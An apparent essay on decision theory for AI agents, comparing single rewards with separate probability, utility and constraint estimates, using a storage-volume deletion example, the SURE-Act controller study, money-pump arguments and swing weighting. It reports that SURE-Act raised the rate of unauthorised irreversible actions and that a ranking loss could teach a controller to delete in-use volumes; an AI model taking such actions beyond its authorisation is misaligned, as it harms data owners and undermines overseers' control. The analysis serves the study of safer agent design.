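The first test in one study was a puzzle with a known solution. One of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess a box or check one first, but each check multiplies the prize by a discount γ between 0 and 1. The best policy is to guess when some box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check the most likely one. The model Qwen3-8B followed this policy in 23% of puzzles when the prompt left out the probabilities and in 94% when it included them. With the probabilities but without a reasoning step, the figure was 20%. The model needed both the probabilities and a reasoning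 step to follow the policy reliably.

Real tasks don't come with probabilities, so Ding and colleagues had to estimate them. For factual questions, they asked the model how likely it was to answer correctly without searching, then adjusted its estimates using questions with known answers. This cut the average gap between stated and actual accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. The model could then compare answering at once with searching first, which improved accuracy but reduced the reward for a correct answer. If the model would be right 60% of the time after a search and searching halves the reward, it should search only when its chance of being right without searching is below 30%. The average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293, a small gain compared with the one in the puzzle.

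In a third task, the model had to read a data file of unknown format. It could guess the format from the file name and run its code, or accept a penalty to test the format first. After reinforcement learning on the combined reward alone, it always ran a test before its first attempt, whether the penalty was small or large. When training also supplied a separate estimate of the likely format, the model changed its approach as the penalties changed, and its average reward was 0.268 instead of 0.259. Both versions had trained on data that linked file names to formats. Training on the combined reward alone had taught the model a habit that was reasonable on average, and it kept testing first even when the penalties made that a bad choice.

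Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, tried a stated formula in simulated homes where two agents share household chores. Their planner lists assumptions, such as that the food is in the living room, and scores each possible plan as likelihood × gain − λ × cost. The agents finished in an average of 42.76 steps with the scoring stage and 47.34 without it. This supports scoring plans by such a formula, but it doesn't show whether separating the estimates helps, because removing the stage removed both the separate estimates and the rule.

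### Why a choice cannot be taken apart afterwards

A designer who records only what the agent chooses cannot, in general, recover the probability and the utility later.

An agent deciding whether to delete the volume will do so if it estimates a 2% chance of losing 4,000 points, because the expected gain of 98 exceeds the expected loss of 80. An agent that estimates a 4% chance of losing about 1,959 points will also delete it, because the expected gain of 96 exceeds the expected loss of about 78. The ratio of gain to loss is the same in both cases, so the two agents would still agree with each other if the savings from freeing the space changed by any percentage.

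Adding more actions doesn't help, as long as the second agent's other utilities differ in the same way. The table gives each action's utility after costs, first if the volume is unused and then if it is in use.

| Action | First agent (2% chance of use) | Total | Second agent (4% chance of use) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 100 / −4,000 | 18 | 100 / −1,959 | 17.6 |
| Tidy the log folder | 18 / 18 | 18 | 18 / 8.8 | 17.6 |
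| Copy, then delete | 95 / −205 | 89 | 95 / −100 | 87.2 |
| Ask, then delete if unused | 70 / −30 | 68 | 70 / −14.7 | 66.6 |

Both agents rank the four actions identically, including the tie. The same construction works for any number of states of the world. Pick any positive factor k(s) for each state s, multiply the state's probability by it, and divide every utility in that state by it. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so divide them all by their sum, N:

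p′(s) = k(s) × p(s) / N

u′(a, s) = u(a, s) / k(s)

When we multiply the two to get an expected utility, the factors cancel:

Σ p′(s) × u′(a, s) = (1/N) × Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Every action's total is divided by the same positive number, so the ranking cannot change. The second agent above comes from the first with a factor of 1 for "unused" and about 2.04 for "in use", which makes N about 1.02. Every choice of factors gives a different agent, and an observer cannot tell these agents apart by their choices among these actions.

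Savage's theorem does not contradict this, even though it produces a single set of probabilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explained in 1990 that the probabilities are unique only if we assume that a given prize has the same utility in every state, which Savage's axioms do not guarantee. In the table, this assumption would rule out the second agent, for whom a tidy folder is worth 18 points if the volume is unused and 8.8 if it is in use.

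In their example, a trader thinks a dollar is equally likely to be worth 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and values a dollar the same either way. She is therefore indifferent between winning a dollar if the rate is 100 yen and winning a dollar if it is 150. An observer who assumes that she values a yen the same at both rates sees her treat 100 yen at the first rate as equal to 150 yen at the second. The observer concludes that she gives the first rate a probability of 60%, which fits her bets as well as her actual 50% does.

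The paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* replies that accounts which yield the same preferences can still differ psychologically, since they may attribute very different degrees of belief. That is compatible with the proof. There may be a fact about what the trader believes, but it takes more than her bets to establish it. With a program, the designer can establish it in advance by storing 0.02 and 4,000 as separate figures and calculating the choice from them. (Whether the figures that a language model reports are the ones behind its choices is a separate matter.)

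The two agents differ when a figure is corrected, for example when an audit finds that 3% of such volumes are in use. Deletion then scores −23 with the first agent's utilities and should stop, but it scores about 38 with the second agent's and should continue. The owner cannot tell from a record of past deletions which correction applies. Even watching the agents respond to evidence may not help, because a log entry that halves the odds of use halves them for both agents, and their choices still agree. Offering them a way to change the odds would reveal more, though ordinary logs rarely contain such offers. Cutting the chance of use by one percentage point is worth 41 points to an agent that could lose 4,000 by deleting, and about 21 to one that could lose 1,959.

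### Three predictions and one ranking

The most direct comparison of separate and merged estimates comes from *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces SURE-Act, a controller for agents that use tools. At each decision point, SURE-Act chooses whether the agent should ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The agent then writes the message or calls the tool.

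Ordinary logs record only what followed from the action the agent took. To find out what would have followed from other actions, Liu, Jiao and colleagues saved the state of a simulated environment, ToolSandbox, at 1,036 decision points. They copied each saved state once for every permitted action, forced the agent to take that action for one turn, and then let it finish the task as usual. For each of the 3,115 resulting outcomes, they measured whether the task succeeded, what the interaction cost, and whether a critical error occurred. A critical error is an irreversible action that the environment accepted without the required authorisation.

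A small language model learned to predict the three measurements separately, and a fixed formula combined them:

Q = success − λ × cost − η × critical error

Both weights, λ and η, were 1. The controller picks the permitted action with the highest Q.

Predicting the three outcomes separately led to better choices than predicting Q directly, by 0.0082 on a scale where a completed task is worth 1. But training on the merged utility helped almost four times as much. The model at first learned only to make each prediction accurate, and its choices improved by 0.0309 when Liu, Jiao and colleagues added a ranking loss, which penalises the model if the totals for two actions are in the wrong order or too close together.

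This result supports the case for a single number. A choice depends on the differences between actions, and three predictions can each be nearly right while their small errors add up to put the actions in the wrong order. An error that affects all the actions equally doesn't change their order. Since accurate predictions can still combine into a bad choice, a designer who wants good decisions should train the agent on decisions.

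The version that did best had both three outputs and a ranking loss on their total, so the result does not favour discarding the parts. But the ranking loss constrains only the total, so it can correct a wrong order by adjusting the predicted success, the cost or the critical error, regardless of which one was wrong. Liu, Jiao and colleagues do not assume that their predictions of success and critical errors are calibrated probabilities. An operator who wants to replace one of the predictions with a better figure, or to change a weight, needs each prediction to be accurate on its own, which has to be checked separately.

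Training with the ranking loss can also produce the wrong order. Each action was tried only once per decision point, and Liu, Jiao and colleagues prove that with such data the loss can favour the action that wins more often over the one with the higher expected utility. In their example, one action is better by 0.9 in 11% of cases and worse by 0.1 in the other 89%. The loss ranks it lower, although it is better by 0.01 on average. The error would be more serious with deletions. If 3% of volumes are in use, deleting a volume turns out better than leaving it alone 97 times out of 100 but loses 23 points on average, and a controller trained with this loss on single outcomes would learn to delete.

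Both gains come from repeatedly splitting the same 82 task families into training and test sets, and neither shows that the controller would do better on other tasks. Across those families, the controller's choices beat the best fixed action by 0.0092, about 8% of what a perfect chooser would have gained. On 89 new families the advantage was zero. The training data were also unstable, since the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points when Liu, Jiao and colleagues repeated the labelling three times. The controller almost never chose to ask the user. In 24 pairs of cases that differed only in whether the user or the environment held a missing fact, it never chose correctly in both cases of a pair.

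Over whole tasks, following the controller at every step lowered the benchmark's overall score by 0.0707. Liu, Jiao and colleagues then added a rule that permanently returns control to the agent once the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row. With this rule, the score rose by 0.0344 on the original families and by between 0.0216 and 0.0575 on the new ones, depending on the size of the agent's model. Most of these gains are uncertain once the analysis allows for variation between families. A simple schedule that intervened about as often, using one fixed action, achieved part of the gain, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

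Critical errors became more frequent in every one of these evaluations that reported them, rising by 2.2 percentage points on the original families. Predicting such errors separately did not prevent the increase. With both weights at 1, the formula counts an unauthorised irreversible action the same as one failed task, so enough extra successes can offset any number of such actions.

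## The case for keeping some quantities out of the total

Raising SURE-Act's weight on critical errors would increase the penalty for an unauthorised irreversible action, but the benefit of completing a task could still outweigh the risk of one. At a weight of 1,000, the controller would accept a one-in-two-thousand chance of such an action to complete one task, so errors would occur over enough tasks.

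Critics of a single total have two reasons for keeping a quantity out of it. First, a total lets a large benefit outweigh a harm that no benefit should justify, often when the benefit and the harm go to different people. If the storage volume holds customers' records, the company keeps the 100 points and the customers bear much of the loss, yet deletion still scores 18 points higher than doing nothing. Second, the formula needs a rate for trading one quantity against another, and there may not be one. An owner can want both cheaper storage and to keep the records without having any figure for how much saving would make up for losing them. In terms of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, refusing to accept a harm for any benefit conflicts with continuity, and having no rate for the trade conflicts with completeness.

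### Pareto dominance and the missing compromise

An agent can sometimes choose between options without an exchange rate between its objectives. This is possible when one option Pareto-dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An agent can compare the four actions this way by keeping two figures for each.

| Action | Expected savings after costs | Expected loss of data |
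|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 98 | 80 |
| Tidy the log folder | 18 | 0 |
| Copy, then delete | 93 | 4 |
| Ask, then delete if unused | 68 | 0 |

Asking dominates tidying because it saves more and loses no more data. No other action dominates another, so deleting, copying and asking all remain. A weighted sum can pick any of these three, depending on w, the weight of a point of lost data relative to a point of savings. Deleting scores highest when w is below about 0.07, copying from there to 6.25, and asking above that. The totals in earlier sections use a w of 1.

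Some undominated options never get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. None dominates another. With weights of w and 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third option never has the highest total.

Whether a weighted sum is enough depends on whether the designer cares only about average results or also about each single outcome. Tossing a coin between the extremes gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, which is better than the compromise on both objectives. If the agent makes the choice thousands of times and only the averages count, the weighted sum is enough. But suppose the objectives are the safety of two customers' files, and the agent can back up one customer's files fully or both customers' files in part. The coin toss then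 leaves one customer with no backup, and the higher average doesn't help that customer.

The example shows a problem only with adding up weighted objectives, which is how designers usually build a reward. Other ways of combining the figures into a single score can still favor the compromise. If each option is scored by the lower of its two figures, the scores are 0, 0 and 0.4, and the compromise scores highest.

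### Vectors, hard limits and strict priority

A designer has three main alternatives to a weighted sum. The agent can keep its rewards as a vector, with one number per objective, and leave the choice among undominated options to a later step. It can maximise one quantity while keeping another within a hard limit. In that case it copies if the limit is 10 points of expected data loss and asks if the limit is 2. Or it can give one objective strict priority, so that savings only break ties between options that are equally safe for the data. Asking and tidying both have zero loss, so the agent asks because that saves more.

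Vamplew and colleagues argue for vector rewards in their reply to *Reward is Enough*. They point out that a single reward is a vector of length one, so a method for vectors also handles single rewards, while reducing a vector to one number loses information. One of their examples is a self-driving car trained on a fixed mixture of travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes much more expensive, someone has to redefine the reward and retrain the car. A car that had learned good policies for many weightings could switch to a suitable one immediately.

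They also want an agent to notice when it has no suitable trade-off. In another of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against workers' safety, damage to products and output. The system could call a responsible person, or shut down safely if nobody answers. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has no time to do either, and people can only review its decision afterwards.

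Most of these advantages come from storing the quantities separately, which people who favor combining separate estimates by a stated rule also recommend. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a utility function or an overseer must still select a policy. If the selection uses a weighted sum, the agent will trade one objective for another just as it would with a single reward. Their strongest argument for vectors is therefore that vectors allow selection rules that no weighted sum can reproduce.

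### What a single reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, worked out how many such rules there are. They considered an agent with several rewards and a rule that ranks all its policies, where a policy determines what the agent does in each situation. The rule may use only the expected total of each reward under a policy, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. They then asked when a single Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, would give the same ranking.

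Skalse and Abate show that if any Markov reward can reproduce a rule for combining several rewards, a weighted sum of those rewards can too. So if no weighted sum reproduces a rule, no Markov reward can. The result extends a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which showed that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate applied their result to four rules.

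| Rule for ranking policies | When one Markov reward can reproduce it |
|---|---|
| Strict priority: compare the first total, and use the next only to break ties | Only if no two rewards rank policies in really different ways |
| Highest worst total | Only if the same reward has the lowest total under every policy |
| Most thresholds met | Only if no threshold separates one policy from another |
| Hard limit: reach a set level on one total, then maximise another | Only if both rewards rank policies identically, no policy exceeds the level or none falls below it |

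The exceptions are cases where the rule has nothing to do. A limit that every policy already meets, for example, is no limit.

A second theorem concerns caution about risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of a policy that reliably earns 5. Many people would prefer it to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. In a one-off choice, a designer could capture this preference by taking the square root of each payoff, which gives 2.24 for the sure thing and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. This generally fails in reinforcement learning. If the discount factor γ is at least 0.5 and a new Markov reward ranks all possible histories as the old one did, its totals can differ from the old ones only by a positive scaling factor and an added constant, which cannot make the agent more cautious. The theorem covers every history that the states and actions could form. If the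 environment allows only some of them, a suitable reward may exist, but the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to build it.

They also studied tasks that depend on what an agent could do, such as always remaining able to return to its starting point. For any one known environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking, because the designer can list the states from which return is possible. No single reward does so in every environment, unless the task did not really depend on possibilities. (Limits based on whether people can recover from an action are of this kind.)

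These results depend on defining a task as a ranking of all policies, which is a demanding definition. If the designer wants only one policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, a Markov reward can always make that policy the best. Skalse and Abate chose the stronger definition because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank mediocre policies correctly.

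Recording more in each state helped with the missing copy in the case for a single number, and it solves part of the problem here. If the state includes the points earned so far, a reward at the end of a task can depend on the square root of the total. This fix does not work for a limit on an average, because no single history shows whether a policy keeps its average loss below 10. Designers can still train agents to respect such limits, and Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for hard limits and for strict priority. The theorems mean only that choosing a better reward cannot replace such an algorithm.

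### Choices without an exchange rate

In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, in a passage that the philosopher Harvey Lederman quotes in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). An agent that drops completeness still has a standard for comparing options. According to *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025), Dubra and colleagues refined Aumann's work in 2004 by showing that several utility functions together can represent incomplete preferences, with one option preferred to another only when all the functions agree.

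Suppose the owner is sure only that a point of lost data matters between one and ten times as much as a point of savings. Across that range, copying scores between 53 and 89, asking always scores 68, and deletion scores between −702 and 18. Copying and asking both beat deletion at every exchange rate in the range, so the agent can rule out deletion without knowing the exact rate. Whether copying beats asking depends on the rate.

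The small-improvement argument, associated with the philosopher Ruth Chang, is meant to show that the owner does not regard copying and asking as equally good, even though she prefers neither. If two options are equally good, any improvement to one should make it the better of the two. Suppose the cost score for copying falls by 1 point. The owner prefers this version of copying to the original, but she still can't say that it is better than asking. So she did not regard the original version and asking as equally good.

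The argument assumes that her judgements are transitive and that her hesitation reflects her preferences, but she might have an exact exchange rate and not know it. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which arguments of this type reveal incompleteness, and conclude that such arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice. They suggest that a problem arguably arises only if the preferences are complete. Someone with complete preferences who favoured neither option would have to rank asking as equal to both the original copying and cheaper copying, while preferring cheaper copying to the original, which violates transitivity.

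Incompleteness has its own drawback. Lederman proves that when preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich set of outcomes, independence conflicts with an axiom he calls negative dominance. Under this axiom, one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. In the compromise example, if the owner accepts every weighting from 0 to 1, the coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) beats (0.4, 0.4) on all of them, because it averages (0.5, 0.5). Yet she prefers neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) to the compromise, so ranking the toss higher violates negative dominance. Lederman keeps negative dominance, gives up independence and shows that a theory of this kind is consistent.

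### The money pump

The best-known objection to incomplete preferences is that someone could exploit a person who has them. Suppose the owner plans to copy the volume at a cost of 5 points. A consultant offers to have the agent ask her first instead, at a cost of 30 points. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. The consultant then offers to switch her back to copying, now at a cost of 6 points. She has no preference between asking and copying at that cost either, so she may accept again. She would then be copying the volume at a cost of 6 points when her original plan had a cost of 5.

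This scheme is unreliable, since she may equally well refuse the second offer. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, develops a version that is meant to force the loss. It relies on a principle of precaution that rules out any path that could leave you with something worse than you can have now and could not leave you with anything better. An owner who follows this principle would escape the simple scheme by refusing the first offer, but in Gustafsson's version following it is meant to lead her to the loss.

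The consultant announces four offers in advance. Accepting one ends the deal, and refusing them all leaves her with copying at 5 points. She works backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ask, for 31 points | Refusing leaves copying for 5. She has no preference, so she might do either. |
| 3 | Ask, for 30 points | Refusing could lead to asking for 31, which is worse, and to nothing better. She would accept. |
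| 2 | Copy, for 7 points | Refusing leads to asking for 30. She has no preference, so she might do either. |
| 1 | Copy, for 6 points | Refusing could lead to copying for 7, which is worse, and to nothing better. She accepts. |

She loses 6 points, although she would have lost only 5 by refusing everything. Gustafsson argues that if it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free, her incomplete preferences must be irrational.

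One reply is that she controls her later choices and can refuse all four offers. She could follow a rule of never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. By the fourth offer she has turned down asking for 30 points, so the rule excludes asking for 31. Refusing the third offer is then safe, and so is refusing the first. The rule also defeats the simple scheme, because someone who gave up copying at 5 points would never accept it at 6.

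Gustafsson's argument excludes this rule by assuming that only the options still available should affect a choice, so an offer the owner refused earlier should not. That assumption is one of ten he lists. In *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elliott Thornley stresses that money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions that may be false, whereas the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem follows from its axioms by proof. He thinks one of the crucial assumptions in money-pump arguments is probably false.

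In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences need not fall for money pumps. He was answering John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that gaps in an agent's preferences would lead it to choose strategies worse than others it could have followed. Bradley reaches a conclusion similar to Petersen's in *Pick the sugar*, using the example of someone who cannot compare a scuba holiday with a safari.

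Critics object that a rule based on past refusals gradually completes the preferences. Once the owner has swapped copying for asking, she refuses to go back to copying at 6 points, much as if she had preferred asking all along. That correctly describes her behaviour after the swap, but she did not need an exchange rate to behave that way. A software agent that starts each session with no record of what it turned down cannot follow the rule.

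### The price hidden in a limit

Someone who refuses to name an exchange rate and sets a hard limit instead may still be setting one implicitly. Suppose the agent wants to maximise savings S while keeping the expected loss L at or below a limit ℓ. The standard method, due to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, is to look for the maximum of

S − λ × (L − ℓ)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is chosen so that the solution respects the limit. At the best solution, λ is the amount of extra savings that the agent could obtain by relaxing the limit by one point. This makes it a price for expected loss.

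Suppose the agent handles 100 volumes like the one in the example, with a total limit of 200 points of expected data loss. Asking about all of them saves 6,800 points. Copying a volume instead saves another 25 points but adds 4 points of expected loss, so the agent can copy 50 and ask about the other 50, saving 8,050. Raising the limit to 204 would allow one more copy, which would save another 25 points, so λ is 25/4, or 6.25. An agent that had no limit but gave data loss a weight of 6.25 would score copying and asking equally. This is the same weight at which the weighted sum switched from one to the other.

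The company had valued a point of lost data at 1 point of savings, but under its limit it gives up 6.25 points of savings to avoid losing one. If the limit were 500, the agent could copy every volume and use the rest of the limit for immediate deletion, which adds 5 points of savings and 76 of expected loss per volume. The company would then give up only about 0.07 points of savings for each point of expected loss it avoided. A supporter of a single number can reasonably ask why the weight on data loss should fall almost a hundredfold because the company chose a different round number as its limit.

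The best argument for a limit is that it lets the owner decide the amount of harm, with the implied weight on harm adjusting to fit. If she sets the weight instead, the amount of harm depends on the agent's estimates of the benefits. For a single volume, with a weight of 10 on data loss, asking scores 68 and copying scores 53. If the agent wrongly estimates the burden of asking at 60 points, asking falls to 38 and the agent copies. Under a limit of 2 points of expected loss, the same mistake doesn't lead the agent to copy, because copying is still over the limit. The limit gives no protection if the agent underestimates the chance that the volume is in use. But a regulator, or the customers whose records are at stake, can agree on a limit without knowing what the company's savings are worth.

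A limit on an objective does not always lead to the same choice as a weight in the total. The two match for the hundred volumes because the agent can mix copying and asking in almost any proportion. But suppose the agent must choose one of three options, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. If the designer requires at least 0.3 on the second objective and then maximises the first, the agent chooses (0.4, 0.4). No weight on the second objective would give that option the highest total.

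### When a tiny risk vetoes everything

Strict priority is harder to defend than a limit because almost every action has some chance of harm. Exploitability is not the reason, since Gustafsson finds only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity, the axiom that strict priority violates.

If keeping data safe has strict priority over savings, asking beats copying because the table gives asking no expected loss. In reality, one time in 100,000, the owner might wrongly say that the volume is unused. If tidying the log folder destroys something important only one time in a million, tidying then ranks above asking, even if freeing the volume were worth a million points. Exact ties in safety almost never occur, so savings almost never affect the choice.

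Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem of how absolute moral prohibitions apply under uncertainty. In their case, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The theory forbids intentionally killing an innocent person, but nobody can be certain whether the skier means to kill. If any chance of innocence forbids shooting, the prohibition also rules out much of ordinary life, but if only certainty of innocence does, it hardly ever applies.

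A total can have a similar defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* says that theories of every kind face the danger of letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate decisions. If somebody enters a loss of a billion points for a destroyed database, a one-in-a-million chance of it subtracts 1,000 points from the total and outweighs everything else in the example. But people can at least correct the billion-point figure, which they can't do under strict priority because it doesn't assign one.

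The usual fix is to apply the prohibition only when the probability of harm exceeds a threshold. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses a related strategy of ignoring sufficiently small chances of violating a duty, which lets absolute theories give guidance under risk. For the storage agent, the rule might forbid any action with more than a 2.5% chance of destroying live data. The agent could then delete one volume immediately, because that carries only a 2% chance.

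Thresholds fail when risks add up. If each deletion has a 2% chance of destroying something, two unrelated deletions have a 3.96% chance and fifty have a 64% chance. The rule allows each deletion but forbids the set, even though the set is only those same deletions. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, lists such cases as one of three dangers for theories of strict priority. The other two are irrelevance to real decisions and absurd demands.

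Applying the threshold to everything the agent does in a month removes the contradiction, but someone has to justify choosing a month and decide whether ten agents at one company share one allowance or get one each. The agent also has to ration its allowance. With an allowance of 2.5%, one deletion on the first day uses most of it, and a far more valuable deletion on the second day is then forbidden. To avoid this, the agent would have to refuse any deletion that saved too little for the share of the allowance it used, which would amount to putting a price on the allowance.

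## What importance weights mean and where cost belongs

People rarely tell an agent how much of one thing they would give up for another. They are more likely to tell it that safety is 50% of the decision, which doesn't settle the tradeoff because that also depends on how much safety is at stake.

Suppose an agent can process a batch of invoices in two ways. Method A takes 10 minutes and gets 1% of the invoices wrong, while method B takes 2 minutes and gets 2% wrong. The operator weights time and errors equally and scores each method on both, from 0 for the worst method on the list to 1 for the best. A scores 0 for time and 1 for errors, and B scores 1 for time and 0 for errors, so both average 0.5. Adding a third method can break the tie by changing the best or worst value for time or errors.

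| Methods on the list | Score for A | Score for B | Score for the added method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| A, B and C (10 minutes, 10% errors) | 0.5 | 0.944 | 0 |
| A, B and D (60 minutes, 2% errors) | 0.931 | 0.5 | 0 |

Nobody would choose C or D. C is as slow as A and makes ten times as many errors, and D makes as many errors as B and takes thirty times as long. Including them still changes how A and B compare. C stretches the error scale from 1 percentage point to 9, so B's extra percentage point is now only a ninth of the scale. D stretches the time scale from 8 minutes to 58, so A's extra 8 minutes are now only about a seventh of it.

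Equal weights make the whole range of one criterion worth as much as the whole range of the other. With only A and B on the list, one percentage point of errors is worth 8 minutes. Adding C lowers that to 0.9 minutes, and adding D raises it to 58 minutes, although the operator set the weights at 50% each time.

Removing an option can have the same effect. Suppose the company gives savings and data safety equal weight when the agent deals with the storage volume. Across the four actions, savings after costs run from 18 to 98 points and expected data loss from 0 to 80. Both ranges span 80 points, so a point of savings counts as much as a point of lost data, and copying scores 0.94 to asking's 0.81. Now suppose the agent loses permission to delete without a copy, which it would not have chosen. Savings then run from 18 to 93 and expected loss from 0 to 4, so 4 points of lost data count as much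 as 75 points of savings. Asking now scores higher than copying, 0.83 to 0.5.

### Swing weighting

The standard remedy is to weight a criterion's swing, the difference between its worst and best levels, instead of its name. *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) quotes the question that the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa posed in 1976: if everything were at its worst level and you could move some things to their best, which would you move?

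*An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (British Government Analysis Function, 2024) gives a procedure for this. People rank the swings, rate them against one another, and scale the ratings to add up to 1. With A, B and C on the list, the operator imagines a method that takes 10 minutes and gets 10% of invoices wrong. She can cut either the time to 2 minutes or the errors to 1%. She chooses to cut the errors, so that swing is rated 100. If she would accept 8 extra minutes to avoid one percentage point of errors, the nine-point swing is worth 72 minutes to her, and the 8-minute swing is rated 8/72 of 100, or about 11. The weights are then about 0.9 for errors and 0.1 for time, and A and B tie again at 0.9. With D on the list instead of C, the same trade-off gives weights of about 0.12 for errors and 0.88 for time, and A and B tie at 0.88.

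Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a worse result on another. "Eight minutes for one percentage point" is a trade-off by this definition, but "50% each" isn't.

A British government manual, *Multi-criteria analysis*, illustrates the method with a family buying a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but his daughter points out that every toaster on their shortlist toasts more evenly than average. Of 100 points, the family gives 30 to the £12 difference in price and only 15 to evenness. For the same reason, safety can reasonably get a lower weight than maintenance costs if all the options are about equally safe.

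### Whether people adjust their weights

Swing weighting works only if people take the ranges into account when they answer. If a criterion's range doubles and each unit still matters as much, its weight should double relative to the others. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results on an index where 0 means people ignored the change in range and 1 means they adjusted fully. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) tested two methods and found that people adjusted too little with both. The results from this study ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 on the index, with a mean of 0.34.

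The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they stated trade-offs. But trade-off questions also led people to weight the most important criterion more heavily than the other two methods did.

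People may ignore the range because they already have one in mind, one of the explanations Fischer considered. Monat also describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron. People responded to the range in only one of them, which used invented scales that they could not relate to anything they knew. Similarly, an operator who gives safety a weight of 50% may be thinking of every incident in the past ten years, while the agent applies that weight to a choice between two backup tools that are almost equally safe.

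Monat gives an example where partial adjustment isn't enough. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each, then compares three cars whose prices differ by at most $200. The most expensive car is best in every other respect and wins if the buyer adjusts fully for the small price range. At an index of 0.62, the figure for swing weighting in Fischer's experiments, the cheapest car wins by 5.07 to 4.94, although it is worst, or tied for worst, on everything except price.

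Monat prefers fixed scales, which run from what the buyer considers a terrible value to what the buyer considers an excellent one, regardless of which options are on the list. *Multi-criteria analysis* recommends fixed scales when people assess options one after another, as agents often do. If the invoice scales run from 0 to 60 minutes and from 0 to 10% errors, equal weights make one percentage point of errors worth 6 minutes. B then beats A by 0.883 to 0.867, whether or not C or D is on the list.

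When 42 people applied both methods to a similar set of cars, six ranked the cheapest car above the middle one with swing weighting, and none did with fixed scales. Monat chose cars with nearly equal prices because he expected swing weighting to do badly on them, and he counted a preference for the cheapest car as a mistake even though it cost $100 less. He also asked people for their weights without mentioning the ends of the scales, so part of the original problem remains. For example, if the time scale for the invoices ran to 120 minutes instead of 60, equal weights would make a percentage point worth 12 minutes, and A would rank first.

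Training doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Parnell and Trainor report that students say they understand swing weights, then go back to rating importance by intuition when the criteria are familiar. They recommend a grid with importance along the top and the size of each criterion's range down the side. A criterion that is high on both must get the largest weight, and one that is low on both must get the smallest. The grid also records the reason for each weight so that someone could check it later.

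### The reply from supporters of a single number

Supporters of a single number can reply that properly elicited weights remove the range problem. Utilities are assigned to complete outcomes, such as "10 minutes and 1% errors", and don't depend on which other options are available. In the storage example, copying scores 89 and asking scores 68 whether or not the agent may delete immediately.

This reply is correct and consistent with the experiments, which show that people are bad at adjusting weights to ranges. A program that stores an exchange rate can make the adjustment exactly for any list. Operators should therefore give agents exchange rates instead of percentages and let the program calculate the weights.

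One exchange rate may not be enough, though. The Government Analysis Function warns that a weighted sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on a third, and treats "it depends" as a sign that it does. A percentage point of errors might be worth 8 minutes if someone checks the invoices before payment and two hours if nobody does. The operator would then have to give a rate for each case or redefine the criteria. (Even correct weights leave the limits of weighted sums described in the case for keeping some quantities out of the total.)

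### Importance as stakes

Importance can also mean the stakes of a decision, or how much depends on choosing well. An agent uses weights to trade one objective for another, and stakes to judge how much time and attention the decision deserves. The Government Analysis Function says that the choice between a simple and a rigorous method should depend mainly on the consequences of a poor decision, and *Multi-criteria analysis* acknowledges that choosing a toaster hardly needs a full analysis.

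A decision can involve a very important objective and still have low stakes. Data safety may be the company's highest priority, but if two copying tools are equally reliable, little depends on which one the agent uses.

Stakes can also rise while the weights stay the same. Suppose the agent finds a second volume that also has a 2% chance of being in use, but every gain and loss is ten times as large. Deleting it gains 1,000 points if it is unused and loses 40,000 if it is in use. Making a copy first costs 50 and cuts the loss to 2,000. Asking the owner still costs 30. Copying now scores 890 and asking scores 950, so the agent should ask. The owner's answer is worth 90 points to an agent that would otherwise copy, up from 9 for the first volume.

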